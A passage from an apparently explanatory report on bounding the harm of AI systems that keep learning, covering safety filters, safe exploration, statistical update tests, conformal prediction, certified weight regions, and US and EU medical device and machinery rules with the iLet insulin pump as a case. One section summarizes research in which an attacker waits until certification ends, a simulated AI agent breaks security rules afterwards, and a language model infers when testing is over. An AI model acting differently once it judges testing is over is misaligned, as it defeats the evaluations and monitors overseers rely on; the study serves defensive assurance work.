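If the cart accelerates at a rate *u* (negative for braking), *h* changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/*b*. With *α*(*h*) equal to *h* per second, the barrier condition becomes

*u* ≤ *b*(*h*/*v* − 1)

At 2 metres per second, the stopping distance is 1 metre and the condition gives these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
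| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

At each moment, a filter picks the permitted command closest to the learner's. If the learner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a distance of 2 metres, the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead. Even if the learner had learned to drive straight at people, the cart would still stop in time.

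This is only true if the engineer's figures are right. In the last row, the cart is 1 metre away, which is just safe according to the formula. But it would hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second if a wet floor cut the braking force to half its rated value, if the sensor overestimated the distance by half a metre, or if the brakes took a quarter of a second to engage. Ames and colleagues point out that noise and modelling errors can push a system outside its safe set, and that the barrier condition then drives it back in. This helps when a drone has strayed over a boundary, but it can't undo the harm if a cart has already hit someone.

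Learned perception makes such errors harder to bound. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, says that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is not yet feasible. It recommends Simplex instead, which leaves the learner in control only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. Somebody then has to check those assumptions. If the cart measures distance with a camera and a neural network that also learns in use, a bad update to the network can change the measured *h*, and the guarantee fails. A monitor therefore has to rely on sensing that is frozen or that comes from a separate device that doesn't learn.

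An override also protects only against the hazard its designers named, so a cart that always stops for obstacles can still drop its load on someone's foot. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) adds that overriding can hide the fact that the learner has forgotten how to behave safely. Operators could guard against this by counting the overrides, since a rising count would suggest that the learner is getting worse.

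### Trying only what is probably safe

Sometimes people don't know in advance which settings of a machine are dangerous, but they know a few that are safe. The algorithm *SafeOpt* starts with those and gradually expands the set of settings it treats as safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used it to tune a four-rotor drone. After each trial, the algorithm updates its estimate of how performance depends on the settings. It then picks out the safe settings that might perform best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one whose estimate is most uncertain. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to handle safety limits separate from performance and different flying speeds, again with tests on a real drone.

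For each setting *x*, the algorithm has a predicted performance *μ*(*x*) and an uncertainty *σ*(*x*). It treats the setting as safe if

*μ*(*x*) − *βσ*(*x*) ≥ minimum acceptable performance

The factor *β* sets how cautious it is. With the right *β*, every setting it tries is safe with high probability.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) that every earlier implementation they knew of had replaced the proven value of *β* with a rule of thumb, usually 2. This voids the safety guarantee, and in their simulations the true performance sometimes fell outside the bounds the algorithm had calculated. Using the proven value requires an upper limit on how irregular the unknown performance function is (technically, its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and engineers currently have no reliable way to derive that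 limit from what they know about a machine. If they set it too low, the algorithm tries unsafe settings. If they set it far too high, the algorithm can get stuck and stop exploring, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer version of this work. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the limit from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

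Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety guarantees on two quantities that engineers are more likely to know: the largest possible measurement error and the fastest rate at which performance can change. Suppose a controller scores 8 at a gain of 1.0, the measurement can be off by at most 0.5, and any score below 5 is unsafe. If the score can change by at most 10 for each unit of gain, every gain within (8 − 0.5 − 5)/10 = 0.25 of the tested one is safe. If the real rate is 20, the score at a gain of 1.25 could be as low as 2.5. The assumed rate can be wrong, but an engineer can check it against physics or a detailed simulation.

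SafeOpt also treats performance as a fixed function of the settings. Fiedler and colleagues mention that each trial wears the machine, so a setting that was safe at first may not be safe after a year of use. A system that keeps tuning itself would have to retest its safe settings periodically, and some of those tests could fail.

### Testing each update

A learner that updates in steps can put each new version through a statistical test before using it.

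*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a test for new policies in reinforcement learning. The user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable error probability *δ*, such as 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of its recorded data to find one promising new policy and the rest to test it. It adopts the policy only if the test shows, with confidence 1 − *δ*, that average performance would be at least the minimum. The test needs separate data because an algorithm that tries many policies on the same data will find some that pass by luck.

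The new policy hasn't run yet, so the test must estimate its performance from records of the old one. It weights each recorded sequence by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one was. If the old policy chose an action half the time and the new one would choose it 90% of the time, each such choice multiplies the weight by 1.8. A sequence of ten such choices has a weight of about 357. A few sequences can dominate the estimate, which is why the test needs so much data when the new policy differs a lot from the old one.

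On a standard simulated task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version of the test could approve improvements after 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with a method that keeps new policies close to the original. Wrong approvals occurred less than 0.6% of the time, compared with the permitted 5%. Thomas and colleagues also ran the test in a simulation of online advertising built on a large company's data, and it made no wrong approvals.

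The risk of a wrong approval accumulates over repeated updates. The original paper gave a limit of 2*δ* on the chance of at least one wrong approval, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to *kδ* for *k* updates. At 5% per update, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total risk at 5% over a year of daily updates requires a *δ* of about 0.014%, which in the strictest version of the test takes only about 2.6 times as much data per update.

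The assumption that the future will resemble the recorded past is harder to satisfy. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if conditions change, and changing conditions are the main reason to want a system that keeps learning. The test also measures average performance, so a new version can pass while doing much worse for a small group of patients.

Whether a test prevents decline depends on which version it compares each update with. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated software that automatically approves updates to a diagnostic program. Each update was compared with the version it would replace. It passed if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program catches) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and lowered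 the other by at most five percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures switched places with each update, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

When the software compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%, a kind of decline that drug researchers call *bio-creep*. When it compared each update with all previously approved versions, both ended at about 78%. The stricter rule still allowed real progress. In another simulation, a program that learned from accumulating data improved from 57% to 95% sensitivity under this rule, with only two or three approved updates.

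The stricter rule failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing. The proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at certain moments, and the software approved some of them. Sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for a program that was never updated, although the average difference over the whole run was only about two points. Feng and colleagues conclude that full automation may be the wrong goal and suggest that experts review the program thoroughly every couple of years.

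### Limiting the average error

*Adaptive conformal inference* promises something even if conditions change in ways nobody foresaw. It applies to systems that predict a range instead of a single value, for instance that a patient's blood glucose in an hour will be between 5 and 8 millimoles per litre. The user chooses a target miss rate *α*, say 10%, and the method widens or narrows the ranges to meet it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give this rule:

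*α*(next) = *α*(now) + *γ*(*α* − miss)

Here *α*(now) is the miss rate the method currently aims for when it sets the range, "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the step size. With *γ* at 0.005, each miss lowers *α*(now) by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises *α*(now) by 0.0005, which narrows it.

The working rate can't go far below 0 or above 1, because below 0 the range includes every possible value and can't miss, while above 1 it is empty and always misses. From this alone, Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* predictions the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

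(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*Tγ*)

where *α*₁ is the starting rate. If the method starts at 10%, this is 181/*T*. After 1,000 predictions, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%, and after 10,000 it could be at most 11.8%. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, where it kept close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis while a version with a fixed rate failed badly for some shares.

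But the guarantee covers only the average, not the next prediction. Starting from 10%, the method can miss 23 times in a row before the range widens to include everything. It can also meet the target exactly by being right about 90% of patients overall but wrong about every patient with a certain rare condition. A range that includes every possible glucose level never misses, but it is useless to a doctor.

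The method also needs the true value after each prediction, which a glucose sensor can supply within the hour but a lender can't get for refused applicants. The guarantee therefore suits tasks with frequent predictions, quick outcomes and small, repairable errors, where continued learning is already fairly acceptable.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

A common way to limit how much each update changes a network's weights is to penalize changes to those that mattered for earlier tasks. Anisimov and colleagues object that a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In their tests, learners with such a penalty forgot how to avoid the hazards of their first task.

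A strict cap on how far the weights can move doesn't by itself limit how much the system's behaviour changes. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1. If every weight rises by 0.001, the total rises by 10, which may be enough to reverse a decision. Changes in one layer then feed into the next. A much larger change to a weight that rarely affects the output might have no visible effect.

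*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to preserve a chosen behaviour while a system keeps learning. The behaviour is stated as a requirement, and the method computes a region around the current weights in which every setting meets it. The system may then learn in any way, but if an update would take the weights outside the region, the software moves them back to the nearest permitted point.

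For the invoice checker from earlier, the requirement is that an invoice with both warning signs always goes to a person, so the weights for a new supplier and a round sum must add up to at least 2. The method typically uses regions with a separate lower and upper limit for each weight. Since both weights start at 1, such a region is safe throughout only if both lower limits are 1. This would have stopped the checker from lowering the new-supplier weight to zero, but it also rules out weights of zero and two, which meet the requirement just as well.

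The guarantee holds whatever data the system learns from, even if an attacker chose them. This makes it a strong defence against poisoning, but only for the behaviour the requirement covers. If the requirement applies to a whole population of inputs, the calculation uses a sample, so there is some chance that the guarantee is wrong. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate speech detection and adapting a model to new languages, and report that it matched or beat the usual ways to prevent forgetting.

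Anisimov and colleagues applied the idea to agents that act. Their method needs a list of every situation in which some action could lead straight to danger, together with the safe actions in each. It kept the agents safe on their original task while they learned new ones, but this doesn't imply that they were safe on the new tasks. The tests were also in small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes. For networks with more layers, the method calculates looser limits, which makes the permitted region smaller.

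A proof can also apply to a system's weights rather than its behaviour. *In-Cell Learning* describes a language model that updates its own weights while the released file stays the same, and proves that training can't take the weights outside a permitted set. The proof doesn't cover how much the model learns and forgets, which the paper measures instead. An unchanged file makes it easier to keep track of versions, but it doesn't limit what the model might do to a user.

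### When an attacker waits for the test to end

Any guarantee that rests on a completed test is open to someone who can wait. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can interfere with a system's inputs or tools. The attacker does nothing until the system has its certificate and then starts. During the test, the system behaves exactly as it would without an attacker, so no analysis of the results can reveal the danger. If nobody inspects the system afterwards, the attacker can cause at least this many extra failures on average:

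*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*)

Here *H* is the number of tasks after certification, *v* is the failure rate under attack, *p* is the normal failure rate, and *γ*, which had a different meaning earlier, is the chance that a sound system doesn't get its certificate. With 1,000 tasks, a 50% failure rate under attack, a 1% normal failure rate, and a 5% chance of refusing a sound system, this comes to about 466 extra failures.

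A stricter test doesn't reduce this number, though it requires more trials. In one of Singh's robot simulations, ruling out a failure rate one percentage point above the normal 45% would take about 22,942 trials, while the experiment had allowed for 40.

Singh also ran such attacks. In simulated robot collaboration, the robots received commands to move too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification. In a banking simulation, an AI agent broke security rules in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of 191 tasks without an attack. The attacker doesn't need to know when the test ends. A language model that received only unreliable hints estimated the chance that the test was over at 7% on average during the test and 74% afterwards.

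Singh's attacker doesn't need the system to learn, but a learner is also exposed to poisoning and drift after the test.

Monitoring that continues after certification and can permanently stop the system helps. Singh's monitor raises an alarm when failures exceed a reference rate by more than chance would explain. It cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew its exact rule and current score, and it raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. Part of this reduction came from stopping early. The agents completed about 12 of their 24 tasks on average, so violations per completed task fell less, from 50% to about 31%.

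The monitor's proven limit on excess failures grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. With a reference rate of 16.8% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit is about 76 excess failures in 1,000 tasks and 260 in 10,000. This could be acceptable for failures that someone can fix. But the monitor needs data on true outcomes, and it cannot prevent irreversible harm before the alarm.

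### Which hazards allow a guarantee

All these guarantees require somebody to define the harm in advance, as a distance, a minimum score, a missed prediction or a list of forbidden actions. Most also require somebody to measure it, whether with a sensor during operation, as with the cart, or from records of past outcomes, as with tested updates.

Designers can sometimes prevent harm without measuring anything, by taking away the means to do it. A motor too weak to injure anyone needs no sensor to limit its force, and a purchasing agent whose account never holds more than €500 can't lose more than that, whatever it learns. This can be the most dependable kind of guarantee for a learner, because it doesn't rely on a model of the world. It works only if the task can still be done within the limits and the learner can't get around them, for example by persuading a person to raise the spending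 limit.

For some harms, neither approach is available. No formula gives the distance between a fair decision on a benefit claim and an unfair one, and an office that uses an AI system to decide claims can't take away the system's power to refuse them. The office could measure complaints instead and guarantee that they stay below some number, but that wouldn't guarantee fair decisions, because people who don't know they were treated unfairly don't complain.

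| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Harm it limits | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor (Simplex, shield, barrier function) | Correct model of the machine and its surroundings; reliable sensing; enough power to intervene | Entering a state that the designer marked as unsafe | Wrong measurements, weaker brakes than expected, or a hazard nobody listed |
| Safe exploration (SafeOpt) | Known safe starting point; known limit on how irregular performance is, or how fast it changes; fixed conditions | Trying a setting that performs below a minimum | A guessed limit, or a machine that wears |
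| Tested updates | Future resembles the recorded past; true outcomes; separate test data | Adopting a version whose average performance is too low | Changing conditions, or small losses that add up |
| Adaptive conformal inference | True outcome after each prediction | Too many misses on average over a long period | Late or missing outcomes, or errors concentrated in one group |
| Certified region of weights | Written requirement; representative examples or a complete list of dangerous situations | Losing a specified behaviour through learning | Situations outside the requirement, or a region too small to learn in |
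| Continued monitoring with a permanent stop | True outcomes; a correct reference rate; a stop that works | Accumulated failures above the reference rate | Irreversible harm before the alarm |

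## What do medical device regulators allow a learning device to do?

Medical device regulators ask for evidence that a device is safe and effective, but seldom for a mathematical guarantee. The evidence comes from tests of one particular version of the device. The United States and the European Union can both approve some later changes in advance, including changes that a device makes by itself, but in practice they allow much less than this might suggest.

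### The American change control plan

A company normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved.

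The FDA can approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker therefore can't get a mediocre device onto the market by promising that it will learn. The condition also means there is an acceptable frozen version to go back to, at least until the world around it changes.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025 (on the 18th, according to the National Law Review). The summary of the reissued text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three parts:

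| Part | What the maker sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and the performance the device should have afterwards |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others |

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, FDA officials Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) describe the first part as what the maker "intends the algorithm to become as it learns". The FDA wants the maker to list a small number of specific, testable changes. Suitable changes include better accuracy from retraining on more data of the same kind, support for another make of scanner, and better performance in a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device's intended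 use has to stay the same.

If a new version fails its tests because of the planned change, the maker must record the failure and may not release that version. Plans are optional and the guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the Act, and the FDA can have it seized.

One of the FDA's invented examples resembles the hospital alarm described earlier. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. In the example, retraining significantly reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the margin, so the maker can release the new version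 without asking the FDA, though it has to update the labelling and tell users.

In a second scenario, retraining does not change the false alarm rate or the sensitivity, but the model can now also predict instability before it begins. If the maker wants to add this to the device's stated uses, it has to submit a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

The second scenario matters more for learning systems. Nothing has gone wrong and the model has become more capable, but the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Much of the appeal of learning is that a system may discover something unexpected. The FDA also has a good reason to be cautious, because staff would have to respond differently to a prediction than to an alarm about something already happening, as in Gerke and colleagues' example of the alarm that came 15 minutes earlier and lost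 its credibility.

### Automatic and local changes

The FDA calls a change automatic if software implements it without human input, review or decision, and it treats "continuous learning" as meaning the same thing. In a public webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the agency's Nicholas Petrick confirmed that the guidance covers such changes and urged makers to discuss any plan for them with the FDA before applying. A plan must state which changes are automatic and how often the maker expects them, which can range from once a year to continuously.

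The FDA gives its main advice on automatic changes in one sentence, writing that makers may help its review if they "clearly establish boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". It gives no example of a boundary.

A boundary is easy to write for the hospital alarm. The maker could let the threshold move only between 110 and 130 beats per minute, in whole beats. That leaves 21 possible thresholds, and the maker could test every one on patient recordings before release. The alarm could never reach an untested setting, although it might still end up with the wrong one for a particular ward. A neural network with millions of weights has far too many possible settings to test this way. Its maker would have to limit what the network does, for instance by capping the dose it can recommend, or make each new version pass a test before use.

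The guidance reminds makers that quality rules require them to review and approve design changes, but it doesn't explain how they can do that when software makes the change on its own. Perhaps approving the range of changes and the tests in advance is enough. If so, the regulator and the maker have approved a set of possible devices without looking at the one a patient ends up with.

A plan must also specify whether a change will be the same on every device (global) or differ between hospitals or patients (local), and what local conditions justify the difference. In the FDA's example of a local change, software recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. As the plan allows, the maker retrains the software for patients with a particular disorder, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, and installs the retrained version only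 at the sites concerned.

The maker would need a new application if the same change required a different reference standard (the measure of the right answer), even though the change was in the plan. An approved plan therefore fixes the source of feedback as well as the range of changes. This usefully protects against a system that starts to learn from whatever signal is easiest to get.

In these examples, people at the company retrain, test and release the model, so the updates are reviewed. None of the FDA's six examples describes a device that retrains itself. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked". No authorised plan is publicly known to let a device retrain its own model in use. One could exist, since public summaries may leave out trade secrets, but it would be a rare exception. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled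 devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices don't use change control plans.

Uptake may be low because makers find the plans too much work, or because they have few changes they can specify years ahead. Neither reason would show that automatic learning is dangerous. But the low uptake means that the American rules offer very little experience of how automatic learning works in practice.

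### Decline through approved updates

A plan can also fail even when everyone follows it. Simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon showed that small permitted losses in performance add up if the software compares each update only with the latest approved version.

The FDA's patient monitor example avoids this because the maker must measure the margin against the original device. If that device detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points, no later version can fall below 88% unless the tests are wrong.

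The FDA recommends comparing each version with its predecessor as well as with the original. If an early update raises sensitivity to 95% and a later one lowers it to 89%, the later version passes against the original but fails against its predecessor. Without the second comparison, hospitals that had got used to the better version would lose six percentage points of sensitivity, and no test would detect it.

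Section 515C also limits how much performance can decline from one company's device to the next. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the new one must match the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore can't use a slightly worse update as its baseline and then perform slightly worse again. This protection ends once the FDA clears the updated device in a later application, because other companies may then use that version for comparison. When the FDA reviews such an application, it looks at how the device now performs but doesn't intend to judge again whether each planned change was adequate.

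All these comparisons need enough patients. Let *p* be the sensitivity and *m* the permitted margin. For an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that an unchanged sensitivity is within the margin of a known original figure, the maker needs roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* at 0.9 and *m* at 0.02, that is about 1,400 patients who became unstable. If each intensive care unit sees two such patients a day, a hundred units can supply them in a week, fast enough to test a global update. A single unit would need almost two years, so a device that adapts to one unit would have changed many times before anyone could test one of its versions on new patients there.

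The maker could instead test each local version on old records. Running the old and new versions on the same patients also reduces the number of patients needed, because the comparison depends only on those on whom the versions disagree. But the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it, and a device that learns automatically raises the same problem. The chance that at least one bad version passes by luck also grows with every nightly test.

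### Notified bodies and the AI Act

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The German notified bodies held that a device that keeps learning in use is in principle not certifiable. They alone wrote the early versions of a questionnaire on AI devices, and in November 2024 they published a new version with the European association Team-NB.

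The joint version, Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), explains that a maker must validate software before selling it, but learning generally changes how the software performs. A large enough change requires a new assessment. The notified bodies add that makers of devices that teach themselves in the field have found it hard to prove that they meet the requirements. They therefore don't consider such devices "certifiable" unless the maker takes measures to keep the device operating safely within the scope of its validation.

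How much the exception allows depends on which measures a notified body accepts, which it decides case by case. Among other things, notified bodies ask whether the maker has defined operating limits, such as dose limits, and how it keeps the system within them. They ask whether the AI's output triggers alarms or controls some other risk. They also ask whether the maker has compared the AI with other methods, and whether its clinical benefit outweighs any added risk. A learning system with a hard dose limit could answer the question about operating limits well, but one that decides when to sound an alarm would have more trouble with the question about alarms, because learning the wrong thing could disable the protection that staff rely on.

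The questionnaire is not law, and it leaves the EU's AI Act for a later revision. The Act allows more learning, at least on paper. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But when a system keeps learning after release, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This is close to the American plan. A provider could hardly meet the condition by writing that the system "will adapt to local data", because that specifies neither the change nor the resulting performance.

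Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning after deployment to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The intensive care model that predicts that patients have no chance of survival, and so keeps them off machines that might have saved them, has such a loop. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much of the loop may remain.

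Neither rule applies to medical devices yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, including medical devices. Until August 2028, a maker who wants to sell a learning device in Europe mainly has to convince a notified body under the older device rules. Even after that, Article 43(4) won't settle every question, because the device rules have their own requirements for reporting and assessing significant changes.

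The American and European systems therefore differ less than their default positions suggest. The FDA has a formal procedure for approving automatic changes and advises makers to set boundaries on them. European notified bodies refuse by default to certify devices that keep learning, but make an exception for those that stay within boundaries. A maker would need much the same evidence for both.

### The international draft

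*Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) is a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from many countries try to agree on common principles. It has no legal force, and it warns that it doesn't fully cover adaptive models. Its wording on feedback loops is almost the same as the AI Act's.

The draft usefully distinguishes two ways to fit a device to a hospital. *Customisation* means adjusting its settings within a range of options that the maker has already validated, while *localisation* means retraining the model on the hospital's own data. The alarm with 21 tested thresholds is an example of customisation. Localisation produces new weights, which nobody can have tested beforehand because they didn't exist. The draft mentions change control plans as a possible route for both, but only customisation keeps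 the original test results directly relevant.

For models that adapt by themselves, the drafters call it critical that each update is verified as safe before it takes effect. They don't say a person has to do this, though they recommend human oversight of checks after updates. They also want makers to control and validate the data that reaches the model, and suggest limiting updates to batches as one way to reduce unwanted access. They warn that deliberate poisoning can be hard to tell from natural drift, since both may look like a slow decline in performance.

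Under the draft, monitoring a customisable device only requires checking that its performance stays within established limits. For an adaptive device, makers should follow the learning itself, including where it is heading and whether the device still matches its approved design. Makers should define an acceptable range of performance beforehand, decide what to do if the device leaves it, and keep earlier versions so that they can roll back. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that someone can see the true outcomes, and the draft sets no limit on how late those outcomes may arrive.

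### An insulin system that learns

The iLet Bionic Pancreas, made by the American company Beta Bionics, is a learning device already on the market. It gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or none, and the FDA cleared it in May 2023 for people aged six and over. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, while too little can cause a dangerous build-up of acid within a day or so and damages the body over years.

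A sensor under the skin reports the wearer's glucose every five minutes, and the pump adjusts the insulin accordingly. With an ordinary pump, a doctor has to set background rates and correction factors, and the wearer has to count the carbohydrates in each meal. The iLet needs only the wearer's body weight to start. At mealtimes, the wearer just tells it whether the meal is about the usual size, bigger or smaller.

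The system then adapts three kinds of insulin doses to the person: background doses, corrections for high glucose, and doses for announced meals. For instance, if glucose stays high after several ordinary breakfasts, the system gives more insulin for the next one without a doctor approving the new dose. The iLet is therefore a learning device, even though it changes a few dosing values rather than the weights of a large network.

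The iLet can't set its own glucose target or change the rule by which it adapts. The target is normally 120 milligrams per decilitre (6.7 millimoles per litre), and people can set it 10 milligrams higher or lower. In the notation used earlier, the state *z* changes from day to day, but the update rule *U* remains the one that the FDA cleared. A new breakfast dose is part of how the cleared device works rather than a modification to it, so it needs no change control plan. "Locked" is therefore too simple a description of what regulators have allowed, since they have accepted a device that changes its doses by a fixed rule.

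The main evidence comes from a 13-week trial that the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79, at 16 American centres, to the iLet (219 people) or to their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose monitor (107 people). The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

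| | iLet | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HbA1c after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Severe low blood sugar, events per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

After adjustment, HbA1c was half a percentage point lower with the iLet, a worthwhile improvement. The iLet group spent no more time than the comparison group with glucose below 54 milligrams per decilitre, a dangerously low level.

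The last row is harder to interpret because people were followed for only a quarter of a year, so the rates correspond to about ten events in one group and three in the other. The difference was not statistically significant, but by a rough calculation, such small numbers are consistent with anything from half to six times the usual rate. The trial showed the benefit but was too small to determine whether the rate of the rarest and worst harm changed.

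The trial tested the device with its learning switched on, which avoids much of the problem that a learner changes faster than anyone can test it. Each of the 219 people ended up with different doses, so no single set of doses was tested much, but the trial tested the same update rule on all of them. If nobody had experienced a particular kind of problem because of the update rule, the rule of three would support the claim that the device causes that problem in fewer than about 1.4% of similar people over 13 weeks. This inference works because each copy of the device learns separately. If all the copies had fed one shared model, the trial would have tested a single learner once.

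The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of learning, because people in the control group used their own treatments rather than an iLet with its learning switched off. An iLet whose doses a doctor reviewed every month might have done as well or nearly as well, but we can't tell from this trial.

Insulin dosing has mixed results on the three criteria. Most errors are reversible, because a wearer who notices falling glucose early can eat sugar and the pump can stop. But nobody can remove insulin that is already in the body, and a severe low during sleep may be fatal. Feedback is fast and measures something close to the harm that matters, though "every five minutes" exaggerates its speed, since injected insulin takes an hour or more to have its main effect and keeps working for several hours. A blocked tube can also make the feedback misleading, because glucose rises when insulin isn't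 arriving, which can look like a greater need for insulin. A wearer who announces meals without eating them would also give the system false data to learn from.

A fixed target and a fixed rule keep the device from drifting towards some other goal, but they don't prove that no sequence of readings could lead to a harmful dose. To address that risk, the FDA relied on evidence from people who used the device and on the wearer's ability to respond to its alarms.

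### What the rules treat as decisive

All these regulators allow a device to keep learning if it will still be within what somebody has validated after it changes. The FDA asks for planned changes with tests, and the notified bodies ask for operation within the scope of the validation. The AI Act calls for changes determined in advance, and the international draft calls for performance within a set range. This condition is a weaker form of the third criterion, because a validated range usually rests on average results in a sample of patients, whereas a bounding guarantee would hold for every patient as long as its assumptions held.

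The other two criteria have less influence. None of these rules puts a task off limits because the harm would be irreversible. The FDA's examples include ventilator settings and alarms in intensive care. For implants and life-supporting devices, the agency mainly encourages makers to consult it early. It weighs benefits against risks and notes that some changes may be unsuitable for a plan whatever the device, but it doesn't list them. The risk of severe harm therefore raises the standard of evidence but doesn't rule out learning altogether.

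Regulators treat feedback mostly as a question of data quality. They require makers to justify their reference standard, keep test data separate and monitor the device after release, but not to estimate how many patients the device could harm before anyone noticed it had learned something wrong. This omission is tolerable when a maker retrains once a year and tests the result. It is more serious when a device changes every night and its mistakes take two years to show up, because the device could follow an approved plan exactly and still harm patients before monitoring detected a problem.

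If a later version of the iLet insulin system could rewrite its own adaptation rule, the 2022 trial would no longer be good evidence for it, because the 219 people in that trial tested a rule that the new device might have replaced. This would be true even though the sensor, the readings every five minutes and the ways the device could harm its wearer would be the same. The maker would need either a limit on the dose that holds under any rule, or a way to test each new rule before a patient depends on it.

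## How do robot and machinery rules confine a learning controller?

Much of the harm a robot can do comes from hitting or crushing someone, and engineers can measure speed, force and distance directly. The rules for factory robots therefore restrict what a robot can do to a person nearby and mostly leave open how it decides where to move. Robot makers can often set limits of this kind, which are hard to set for an insulin pump.

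This works only if the learner doesn't control the safety stop. Suppose a learner chooses the movements of a robot arm that packs boxes and gets faster with practice, while a separate laser scanner and a fixed safety controller stop the arm when someone comes close. If the learner learns a bad movement, the arm may drop boxes or stop too often. Now suppose the arm follows a fixed program, and a learner watches camera images and decides when to stop it. If that learner learns to classify people in orange vests as shelving, the arm won't stop for them.

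The camera learner performs a *safety function*, which the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. *Allgemeine Grundsätze für die sicherheitstechnische Bewertung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (2021), a set of principles from DGUV Test, the testing service of Germany's statutory accident insurers, requires that systems that keep learning have no dangerous influence on safety functions, because someone would have to verify these systems as continuously as they change. It also requires that the safety-related parts take priority over the rest of the control system and that the AI be unable to tamper with them.

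### Limits on distance and force

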